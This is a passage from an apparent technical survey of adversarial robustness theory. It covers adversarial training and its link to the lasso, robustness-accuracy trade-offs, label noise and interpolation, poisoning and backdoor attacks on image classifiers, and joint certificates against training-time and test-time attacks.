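Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. For Gaussian noise and bounded features, a radius of order √(log d/n) is enough with high probability.

Several theorems show that a radius of this order is sufficient for good prediction by bounding the mean squared difference between the fitted and true predictions at the clean training inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues obtain a bound of order √(log d/n) when ‖w*‖₁ is bounded, with no assumption about sparsity or correlations. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) proves the faster rate k log d/n when only k true weights are nonzero and a restricted eigenvalue condition holds. This condition ensures that nearly sparse changes to the weights noticeably change the predictions. An earlier result shows that no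 estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor over all k-sparse weight vectors.

The constants are too large for the faster bound to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. With n = 10,000, d = 20,000 and k = 10, Xie and Huo's radius is about 0.17 and their theorem allows a squared error of more than 600 times ‖w*‖², the squared length of the true weights. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, always predicting zero gives an error of only about ‖w*‖². Their bound also stays positive as the noise goes to zero, whereas standard lasso bounds shrink with the noise variance.

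Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, extend these results to a family of attacks that share one budget across the training examples. If the adversary moves example i by tᵢ, the budget is

((1/n) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε, with p between 2 and infinity.

At p = ∞, the adversary can perturb each example by at most ε, which gives adversarial training. At p = 2, it can perturb some examples more than others, which gives the square-root lasso, where the square root of the mean squared residual replaces the mean squared residual in the lasso. For p below 2, the robust loss would be infinite, because the adversary could stay within its limit while moving a tiny share of the probability mass far enough to increase the squared loss without bound.

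Every method in the family can reach the 1/√n rate in general and the 1/n rate under sparsity and eigenvalue conditions. The radius that achieves these rates can be chosen without knowing the noise level. However, Stefansson and colleagues' bound for the faster rate grows with k², while Xie and Huo's grows with k. In simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞, errors fell at the predicted rates.

A default radius can remove the need to try many penalties on held-out data. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2025), Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues tested a default radius on the genomes of 504 wheat lines. Adversarial training explained 35% of the variance in a plant trait, compared with 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Their specialised solver took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose solver hadn't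 finished after a day.

These results show that adversarial training can fit a sparse regression well, but they don't show that it protects against a particular attacker. The recommended radius shrinks as n grows, while a real attacker's radius doesn't depend on the amount of training data. Even if the attacker's radius is known, training with the same radius may not be best. In some of the 2023 experiments, a different radius gave a lower error under attack.

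### The lasso as a defence against perturbed training features

The lasso also has an exact interpretation as a defence, but against a different set of perturbations. In *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor consider an adversary who perturbs the columns of the training matrix. A column contains one feature's values in all n examples, and the adversary may change it by a vector of Euclidean length at most c. They prove that the worst-case length of the residual vector is

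‖y − Xw‖₂ + c‖w‖₁.

By the triangle inequality, perturbing column j can add at most c|wⱼ| to the length of the residual vector. The adversary can reach this bound for all columns at once by moving each column parallel to the residual vector, in whichever direction makes the residuals larger. The square-root lasso minimises this worst case. It has the same solutions as the ordinary lasso, but at different penalties, and the correspondence between the penalties depends on the data.

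This gives another explanation for why the lasso sets weights to zero. Xu and colleagues show that a set of features gets no weight if some allowed perturbation makes them all irrelevant. For example, if every column has length 1 and c = 0.1, the lasso can leave out a set of features when each one's projection onto the span of the response and the remaining features has length at most 0.1. With 10,000 examples and ten relevant features, the projection of an unrelated feature typically has length 0.033, well below 0.1.

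The column-wise adversary can concentrate its changes on the examples with large residuals. The adversary in ℓ∞ adversarial training can change every entry of the matrix by up to ε, but it can't use one example's unused budget on another. These perturbations change each column by at most ε√n, so the square-root lasso with c = ε√n guards against all of them, and against other perturbations too.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, show that the robust and penalised problems are not equivalent when every entry of X can change by up to ε. The worst-case residual length then lies between ‖y − Xw‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁ and ‖y − Xw‖₂ + ε√n‖w‖₁. With n = 10,000 examples, the penalties in these bounds differ by a factor of 100. The lower bound is accurate when a single example accounts for nearly all of the residual. For normally distributed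 residuals and small ε, the effective penalty is about 0.8ε√n, close to the ε√n in the upper bound. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also prove that when a robust problem and its penalised counterpart are not equivalent, a solution of the robust problem may not solve the penalised one at any penalty.

### What the link between the two threat models establishes

For a fixed dataset, defences against perturbed training features and perturbed test inputs can lead to the same kind of optimisation problem, which is to minimise the largest loss over a set of hypothetical changes to the training matrix. The formulas require no assumptions about how the data arose.

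These results don't show that the lasso recovers the true weights after someone has perturbed the training features. In the earlier one-feature example, feature noise lowered the least-squares slope from 1 to 0.8. A lasso with λ = 0.1 lowers it further, to 0.72, while the correction for measurement error restores it to 1. The robust problem shrinks the weights to limit how much further perturbations can worsen the fit, whereas measurement-error methods try to undo a perturbation that has already happened. Bertsimas and Copenhaver describe measurement-error methods as taking an optimistic view of the uncertainty in the features, and the robust approach as guarding against the worst case.

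A perturbation of 0.1 in every entry changes a column by 0.1√n, so protecting against it requires the penalty c to grow with √n. Penalties chosen for good prediction on clean data grow more slowly. With n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, √(log d/n) is 0.026, so a penalty of that order protects against changes of only about 0.026 per entry, ignoring constants. With a hundred times as much data, that protection falls to about 0.0026 per entry.

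Column limits also exclude an adversary who replaces whole examples, because one replaced example can contain arbitrarily large values. Relatedly, Xu and colleagues prove that an algorithm favouring sparse solutions can't be stable, where stability means roughly that changing one training example has little effect on the learned model.

For test-time attacks, the formula gives a more direct guarantee. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε changes any prediction by at most ε‖w‖₁, which the learner can compute by summing the absolute weights. This bound holds for every new input and any w, even one learned from corrupt training data. It limits the error an attack adds but doesn't ensure that the original prediction was accurate.

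### When robustness costs accuracy

Even with unlimited data, the most accurate linear predictor may not be the most robust. The true weights w* minimise the error on clean inputs, while smaller weights reduce the effect of an attack. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, use an exact formula for Gaussian features. If C is the mean squared error on clean inputs and N is the dual norm of w, the error under attack is

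C + ε²N² + 2√(2/π)·εN√C.

Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, w* has length 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and a Euclidean adversary has radius ε = 0.5. Among predictors with the same clean error, the one with the smallest Euclidean length is a multiple of w*, so the best defence only rescales the true weights:

| Weights | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
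| w* | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.73w* | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Once ε reaches about 1.12, the best linear predictor gives every feature zero weight. This radius doesn't depend on d, while a typical input has length √d. With 10,000 features, the adversary therefore needs to move inputs by only about 1% of their length.

For two balanced Gaussian classes, the same kind of Euclidean attack created no trade-off. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier with a threshold of zero changes none of its labels, but halving all the weights of a linear regression halves every prediction.

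Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) began the study of this trade-off for Euclidean attacks on independent features of equal variance. According to Dohmatob and Scetbon, Javanmard et al. computed the exact curves of the best combinations of clean and robust error, and also found a trade-off for adversarial training. Their analysis of adversarial training covers finite data, where estimation error worsens the trade-off. Later work by Javanmard and Mehrabi found a milder trade-off when the data have low-dimensional structure.

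Dohmatob and Scetbon extend the analysis to any norm and to correlated features, but only up to constant factors. They show that, among linear predictors, one that minimises

(clean error) + ε²N²

has nearly the lowest error under attack. For ℓ∞ attacks on independent features, this predictor subtracts a fixed amount from each true weight and sets small ones to zero, as the lasso does. In this case the learner has unlimited data and would know the true support, but the best defence may still leave out relevant features.

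The theory also gives a "free lunch" threshold, a level of clean error beyond which giving up more accuracy improves robustness by at most a constant factor. For Euclidean attacks on independent features of variance 1, a predictor reaches this threshold when its weights differ from w* by a fraction ε²/(1 + ε²) of w*'s length. At ε = 0.5 this fraction is 20%, and using 0.8w* in the example gives an error under attack of 0.794, close to the optimum of 0.787. But because the theory ignores constant factors, even the true weights count as near-optimal, with an error of 0.90.

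The trade-off can be much larger when the true weights rely on many weak signals. The following two problems both have 10,000 independent features, no response noise and a radius of 0.1, and in both, feature j contributes 1/j² to the variance of the response. In the first, all weights are 1 and feature j has variance 1/j². In the second, weight j is 1/j and all features have variance 1.

| Problem and attack | Error under attack, true weights | Error under attack, first ten weights only |
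| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights, Euclidean attack | 100 | 0.35 |
| Weights of 1/j, ℓ∞ attack | 0.96 | 0.33 |

Keeping only the first ten features raises the clean error from zero to 0.095 in both problems. With a million features, the true weights' errors under attack would rise to 10,000 and 2.1, respectively, while the ten-feature predictors' errors under attack would stay the same.

For Euclidean attacks, Dohmatob and Scetbon identify a sharp threshold when both the feature variances and the squared weights follow power laws. If the squared weight of feature j falls faster than 1/j, the sum of the squared weights stays bounded as features are added, and accurate predictors are also robust up to a constant factor. If it falls at the rate 1/j or more slowly, the sum grows without limit, and accuracy conflicts with robustness. More data can't resolve this conflict. In their simulations,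 least squares approached the true weights as the sample size grew, and its error under attack approached the high error of those weights.

The lowest achievable error under attack depends on how sparse the true weight vector is. In the opening example with ε = 0.1, every linear predictor has an error under attack of at least 0.34 when the true vector has a single nonzero weight of 1. When it has a hundred weights of 0.1, the minimum is 1.23, close to the 1.25 that results from predicting zero for every input. These limits apply to linear predictors, and a nonlinear predictor might do better, as thresholding did in the Bernoulli classification problem.

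### Regression without a linear model

Nonparametric regression assumes only that the response is a smooth function f of the features, plus noise. Suppose there is one feature and f has a slope of at most 1. As with the pictures of a 4 and a 9, the adversary can move two inputs that are 2ε apart to their midpoint. If f differs by 2ε between them, any prediction at the midpoint is wrong by at least ε for one of the two. This is true even if the learner knows f exactly, in which case predicting f(x′) at the perturbed input x′ is never wrong by more than ε.

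If the learner has to estimate f, its largest error under attack is at most its largest ordinary error plus ε. For functions with smoothness β in d dimensions, the best achievable worst-case rate is therefore of order

(log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)) + ε^min(β,1).

The first term is the classical rate for estimating a whole function without an attack, and the second is, up to a constant, the most that f can change within the adversary's reach. No estimator can improve on either term by more than a constant factor, and an estimator that is optimal without an attack achieves their sum. The classification rates of Zhang, Peng and Yang have similar sample and attack terms. With β = 1, one feature and a million examples, the sample term is about 0.024, ignoring constants, so more data help little against an adversary with a much larger radius.

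This guarantee fails for methods that fit every noisy training response exactly. Such a method can still have a low average error on clean inputs, because its prediction may be far from f only in narrow spikes around the training points. But a test-time adversary can move an input onto one of those spikes.

Suppose 1,000 training inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and ε = 0.01. About 20 training points lie within ε of a typical test input, and the largest noise value among them is about 2.2σ. The adversary can move the input to the point with that noise value, causing an error of about 2.2σ, give or take the change in f over a distance of at most 0.01. With 100,000 examples, about 2,000 points are within ε and the error rises to about 3.6σ. More data make every interpolating method less robust here, while a method that averages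 out the noise gets closer to the optimum.

The argument requires training points close to the test input, so it is weaker in high dimensions. With a million training inputs spread evenly over a ten-dimensional unit cube, an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.1 can reach only 0.1 training points on average. At a radius of 0.2, the average is about 105.

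## How corrupted training data affect robustness at test time

When a classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones, a test-time adversary can move nearby inputs onto the points where the classifier has learned a wrong label. A regression method that passes through every noisy response has the same weakness.

### Why fitted label noise leaves inputs open to attack

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, turned this idea into a theorem that holds for any distribution of inputs. It takes two classes and random label noise at rate η. For a bounded region C of the input space, let P(C) be the probability that an input falls in C, and let N be its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that together cover C. If

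n ≥ 8N·ln(2N/δ) / (η·P(C)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all n labels has a robust risk of at least P(C)/4. This is an impossibility result for interpolating classifiers, whatever method produced them. With more than two classes, only the constant changes.

The proof has four steps:

1. At least half of the inputs in C share a true label, say "cat". Cover these cats with N balls of radius ε/2.
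2. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the cats. The remaining balls still hold at least half of them.
3. Each training cat has a chance of at least η/(2N) of landing in a given remaining ball with a wrong label. With n examples, every remaining ball probably contains a mislabelled cat.
4. Two points in the same ball are at most ε apart, so the adversary can move any cat in the ball onto the mislabelled one, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

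Half of the cats, who make up at least half of C, are therefore open to attack.

For example, with one feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 and 10% label noise, twenty intervals cover the range, and about 10,700 examples are enough to guarantee a robust risk of at least 25% with 95% confidence. Robustness suffers with far fewer examples. With 1,000, about 100 labels are wrong, and over 99% of inputs lie within 0.05 of a mislabelled point.

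### Where the theorem stops explaining the damage

In high dimensions the covering number becomes enormous. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. This estimate is rough, since covering the whole cube of possible images takes 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, but a dataset of that size is also impossible. Yet earlier experiments by Sanyal and colleagues found that label noise made networks vulnerable with only 50,000 MNIST images.

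Real images fill only a small part of the cube, so their covering number might depend on a much smaller dimension k. Paleka and Sanyal tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 results. The error under attack reached 80% either with 70% label noise and a radius of 0.001, or with 10% noise and a radius of 0.004. If the theorem explained both results, quadrupling the radius would have to offset a sevenfold drop in noise, so 4ᵏ would be about 7. This gives k = 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs.

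A smaller region C can make the theorem useful at realistic sample sizes, but the conclusion is weaker. For example, a single ℓ∞ ball covers a cube with sides of length ε. If 20% of inputs fall in that cube and there is 10% label noise, about 1,500 examples are enough to guarantee a robust risk of at least 5%, in any dimension.

No better general bound is possible, though. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, where the true label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. Their classifier fits all the training labels by departing from the true rule only at the mislabelled training points themselves. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that almost no test input lies within 1/4 of a mislabelled one. The robust risk tends to zero as d grows, even with 1.01ᵈ training examples (about 19 trillion for d =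 3,072).

The damage in real networks must therefore depend on how they fit wrong labels, as well as on how many they fit. In one of Paleka and Sanyal's constructions, all inputs lie on a line in the plane. The classifier fits each wrong label with a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line at a single point and whose wide bar lies just above it. Clean inputs almost never meet a stem, but an adversary can push them up into a bar, so a few wrong labels expose a constant fraction of inputs. A classifier that fits the same labels without the bars exposes only a fraction of order ε. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that networks with one hidden layer behave more like the first classifier and become vulnerable at a sample size polynomial in the dimension and the network's width, but nobody has proved this.

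### Random, chosen and human label errors

Random label noise was far less harmful than chosen corruption for error on clean inputs, but the difference is smaller for interpolating classifiers under test-time attack. Paleka and Sanyal compare random noise with a poisoner who adds ηn mislabelled points wherever they make the most inputs vulnerable to attack. With twice the test-time attack radius and a sample larger by a factor of order log n, random noise makes at least half as many inputs vulnerable as the poisoner does.

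Any mislabelled point in one of the poisoner's balls of radius ε is within 2ε of everything else in that ball, so random noise only has to hit each important ball once. The formal theorem counts inputs near a mislabelled training point and excludes those near the true boundary between classes.

Random label noise is nearly as harmful as poisoning at the same rate of wrong labels, but the theorem's guarantee can require a larger number of them. Suppose a poisoner exposes half of all inputs by placing 100 wrong labels among 10,000 examples. For random noise at the same 1% rate, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that at least a quarter of inputs are exposed once the sample reaches about 304,000 examples. About 3,000 of those have wrong labels, 30 times as many as the poisoner used.

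Paleka and Sanyal found that networks trained to fit human labelling errors were more robust than networks trained to fit random errors at the same rate. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each label was the majority vote of three people. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on human errors were almost as robust as networks trained on correct labels.

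Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few others nearby for an adversary to exploit. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did have higher memorisation scores, meaning that a network predicts them much worse if it hasn't trained on them. However, people's wrong labels also tend to come from similar classes, unlike random ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of which images people mislabel from the effect of which wrong labels they choose.

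### Adversarial examples as poison

Training-time adversaries can also sharply reduce test accuracy without changing any label. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, then used projected gradient descent to perturb each training image so that the network misclassified it. No pixel value changed by more than 8/255, and every image kept its correct label. A new network trained on the perturbed images classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after clean training and 10% for random guessing. Random noise with the same limit lowered accuracy only to 90.52%.

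The new network fitted the perturbed images almost perfectly, yet it correctly classified only 6.16% of the clean versions of the same images. Fowl and colleagues explain that a dog picture altered to look like a cat to one network contains faint patterns that normally indicate cats. A second network trained on that picture learns to associate those patterns with the label "dog", so it classifies clean images of cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues relabeled each perturbed image with the first network's wrong prediction, accuracy on clean test images rose to 75.69%.

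This adversary changes every example slightly instead of replacing a fraction η of them, and the attack depends on reaching nearly all of them. When 20% of the images stayed clean, accuracy was 88.2%, about the same as from training on the clean 20% alone, so the perturbed images neither helped nor harmed the learner.

Adversarial training is a good defence here. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that if the attacker moves each training input by at most ε, then for every classifier

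(ordinary risk on the original data) ≤ (robust risk at radius ε on the perturbed data).

Each original input lies within ε of its perturbed version, so the worst input within ε of the perturbed version is at least as bad for the classifier as the original. A low robust risk on the poisoned data therefore guarantees a low ordinary risk on clean data, but the theorem doesn't show that training can achieve a low robust risk. The guarantee also doesn't cover wrong labels or replaced examples, because the original example is then no longer nearby with the same label.

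Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8/255. The table shows accuracy on clean test images:

| Training method | Clean training images | Perturbed towards a wrong class | Perturbed towards their own class | One random pattern per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.6% | 15.7% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| With added random noise | 94.3% | 17.3% | 63.4% | 27.6% |
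| Adversarial | 85.2% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 84.6% |

In the last column, the attacker adds the same random pattern to every image of a class. Because the pattern predicts the label, the network learns the pattern instead of the picture. Adding random noise during training helps against these patterns but barely helps against the other attacks. Adversarial training restores accuracy to roughly the level it usually reaches, about nine percentage points below that of standard training on clean images.

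Fowl and colleagues found the same for their strongest poisons. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.0%, while none of the other six defences they tried raised it above 25%.

### Poison that undermines adversarial training

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, found a poison that removes the robustness adversarial training should provide but leaves accuracy on clean test images intact, so good clean accuracy doesn't show that a model is still robust. The attacker pushes each training input towards its own class, which makes fragile features look reliable.

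The model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature has mean y, and d weak features have mean ay, where a is small. All have standard deviation σ. The attacker adds εy to every feature of every training example, so the weak features now have mean (a + ε)y. Adversarial training at radius ε cancels this shift, so the learner ends up with the same weights as if it had trained on clean data without any defence.

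With a = 0.01, σ = 1/3, d = 30,000 and ε = 0.02, those weights classify almost every clean input correctly. At test time, the adversary moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.01 to −0.01, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still 99.8% accurate under the same attack.

The learner can recover by training at a larger radius. In this model, a radius of ε + a is enough to remove the weak features, while at any smaller radius the classifier still relies on all of them. For an arbitrary distribution, Tao and colleagues show that a radius of 2ε suffices, because every point within ε of the original input lies within 2ε of the perturbed one. As before, this guarantees only that the robust risk on clean data at radius ε is no higher than the robust risk on poisoned data at 2ε, which may be high.

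On CIFAR-10, the poison changed the results of adversarial training as follows, with a test-time attack at 8/255:

| Training images | Training radius | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would think the poisoned data had improved the model. Four older poisons, designed to lower clean accuracy, left accuracy under attack between 44.8% and 47.3%. The new poison also works only if the attacker controls most of the data. Under a somewhat weaker test-time attack, the model's accuracy was 37.6% when the attacker had perturbed every training image. When 80% of the training images were clean, it was 50.6%, the same as with no poison.

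In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) studied an older poisoning attack that doesn't require knowing which network the victim will train. Adversarial training and simple image transformations both weakened the attack, and it reduced test-time robustness only slightly. They also found that the perturbed images are linearly separable, which can reveal the tampering to a user.

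### Why a robust model may learn a backdoor more easily

Adversarial training usually doesn't cover backdoor triggers. An ℓ∞ limit allows only a small change to each pixel, while a trigger may replace a few pixels completely. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can even make a backdoor easier to plant. They added a small pattern to the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the class that the attacker wanted the trigger to produce, so the labels stayed correct.

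| Dataset | Backdoor success, standard training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Accuracy under test-time attack, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 18.4% |

Adversarial training also reduces the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of images poisoned, the backdoor attack succeeded 15.2% of the time after standard training and 88.9% after adversarial training.

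Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features that each network uses. Adversarial training favours patterns that survive small changes over fragile ones. A bright patch that appears only in one class survives small changes and predicts the label well, so adversarial training favours it. The meta-review that NeurIPS published with the paper argued that explaining the result through features would be clearer than presenting it as a general trade-off.

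The effect also depends on the labels staying correct. If the attacker can change labels, the trigger indicates a different label from the rest of the image, and the model has to learn the trigger to fit the data, even under standard training. In this setting, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 after standard training, so adversarial training could not increase its success rate.

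Adversarial training can make other defences more or less effective. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that look for poisoned examples before training. On CIFAR-10, the methods found 82% and 100% of the mislabelled poison aimed at a standard network, but only about half of the correctly labelled poison aimed at an adversarially trained one. Another method, which reconstructs the trigger from the finished model and then trains the model to ignore it, worked better on adversarially trained networks. After this defence, attacks using a complex trigger still succeeded 39.3% of the time on a standard network, compared with 1.2% on an adversarially trained one.

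*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes several such studies as finding that robustness to some test-time attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that the effect depends on the perturbations used in training. When the backdoor trigger was a small patch on CIFAR-10 images, the backdoor still worked every time after ℓ∞ training at 12/255. At 16/255 the success rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Training against perturbations that shift pixels to new positions lowered the success rate to 3.0%, probably because shifting pixels distorts the patch, and kept accuracy at 84.2%.

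Faint triggers spread over the whole image gave the opposite result. Training at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 reduced the success rate of one such trigger from 98.5% to 4.6%, while shifting pixels did not work well. Random noise that lowered clean accuracy by the same amount left the success rate at 56.9%, so chosen perturbations were again much more effective than random ones.

A defender usually doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of perturbation. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, combining them reduced the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, one whole-image trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time. The combined method used an ℓ∞ training radius of only 2/255, so it should protect less against the usual test-time attack at 8/255.

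### Learning a robust rule from wrong labels

Wrong labels make an interpolating classifier vulnerable because it fits them. A learner that tolerates some training errors can do much better. Suppose there are two classes, random label noise at rate η, and a finite class H that contains a rule with zero robust risk. On a noisy example, a rule's expected robust loss is

- η if it gives the right label everywhere within ε of the input;
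- 1 − η if it gives the wrong label everywhere within ε;
- 1 if it gives both labels somewhere within ε, since the adversary can then always cause a mismatch.

A rule with robust risk R therefore has an expected robust loss of at least η + (1 − 2η)R. With 20% noise, the perfect rule has a loss of 20% and a rule with 10% robust risk has a loss of at least 26%. This difference is detectable with enough data, so minimising the robust training loss over H is sufficient for learning.

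The counting argument for corrupted training data also works for robust errors. When H contains a perfectly robust rule and the adversary replaces ηn examples, the rule in H with the fewest robust training errors has a robust risk of at most 2η + γ, for any small γ > 0 and a large enough sample. Apart from γ, this equals the nasty-noise floor for fixed labels on clean inputs, so adding a test-time adversary doesn't raise that floor in this case.

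Searching H may take too long, but half-spaces have more structure. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) covers efficient robust learning under random label noise in its study of computation. A half-space's robustness depends on the margin. If we scale the weights w so that an attack of radius ε changes the score wᵀx by at most ε, the classifier withstands every attack on inputs whose score has the right sign and an absolute value above ε.

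A convex loss can find such a rule despite the noise. For a training example with score s = y·wᵀx, where y is the possibly wrong label, let the loss be

- (1 − η)(ε − s) if s ≤ ε;
- η(ε − s) if s > ε.

Averaged over the label noise, this loss is 2η(1 − η)ε for every input that w classifies correctly with a margin of at least ε. Increasing the margin beyond ε lowers the loss slightly if the label is right and raises it much more if the label is wrong, and the two effects cancel on average. The average loss rises when the margin falls below ε. With 20% noise, the minimum is 0.32ε, and an input with margin ε/2 has an expected loss of 0.56ε.

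If some linear rule has a margin of at least ε on every input, a learner whose average loss is within 0.0024ε of the minimum leaves at most 1% of inputs open to an attack of radius ε/2. The learner has to know η or try several values of it. The loss is convex, so standard methods can minimise it efficiently.

### Abstaining when the data leave room for doubt

Maria-Florina Balcan and co-authors study learners that guarantee the correctness of individual predictions and may abstain on the rest. When an attacker poisons the training data, each guaranteed label is correct as long as the attacker stayed within a stated corruption budget, even if the attacker knew the test input in advance. They have also studied reliability guarantees for test-time attacks.

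The same idea can handle both attacks at once if H contains the true rule. The learner keeps every rule in H that disagrees with at most ηn of the training examples. The true rule is among them, because the adversary altered at most ηn examples. Given a test input x′, the learner predicts a label only if all the remaining rules give that label everywhere within ε of x′. The original input lies in that neighbourhood, so the prediction is correct.

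Suppose 1,000 training inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the true label changes at 0.5. With η = 1% and ε = 0.05, a learner trained on clean data can't rule out any threshold between 0.49 and 0.51. It abstains on inputs within 0.05 of that range, which make up 12% of clean inputs. The two adversaries together can raise the abstention rate to 22%, but they can't cause any errors.

### Certificates for both budgets

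Nobody can list every neural network that fits a training set, so certificates for networks need another approach, such as combining the vote used against targeted poisoning with a test-time certificate for each voter. In the earlier example, 500 of 700 voters agreed, so changing fewer than 150 training examples couldn't reverse the vote. If each of those 500 also provably gives the same label everywhere within ε of the input, the winning label stays the same even when the adversary both changes fewer than 150 training examples and moves the input by up to ε.

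The difficulty is that each voter trains on little data. Ten voters on CIFAR-10 would have 5,000 images each. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, adversarial training on 5,000 clean images gave 30.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.6% on all 50,000. The certificate would also cover only three altered images if nine of the ten voters agreed.

Abstract Gradient Training (Sosnin et al.) uses a single model. At each training step, it bounds the values each parameter could take under any allowed change to the training data. Ordinary test-time certificates hold only for fixed parameters, so they don't cover a model that an attacker may have influenced during training. A joint certificate has to cover changes to both the parameters and the input.

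For a linear score wᵀx, the calculation is short. If training-time corruption can change each of the d weights by at most r, and a test-time adversary can move each feature by at most ε, the score changes by at most

ε‖w‖₁ + r‖x‖₁ + drε.

With 100 weights of 0.1, ‖x‖₁ = 80, r = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the three terms are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05. The prediction is safe from both adversaries if the score is further from the decision threshold than their sum, 1.35. Neither separate certificate ensures this, since they require distances of only 0.5 and 0.8. For a deep network, the limits on the parameters usually allow models that an attacker couldn't produce, so a failed certificate doesn't show that an attack exists.
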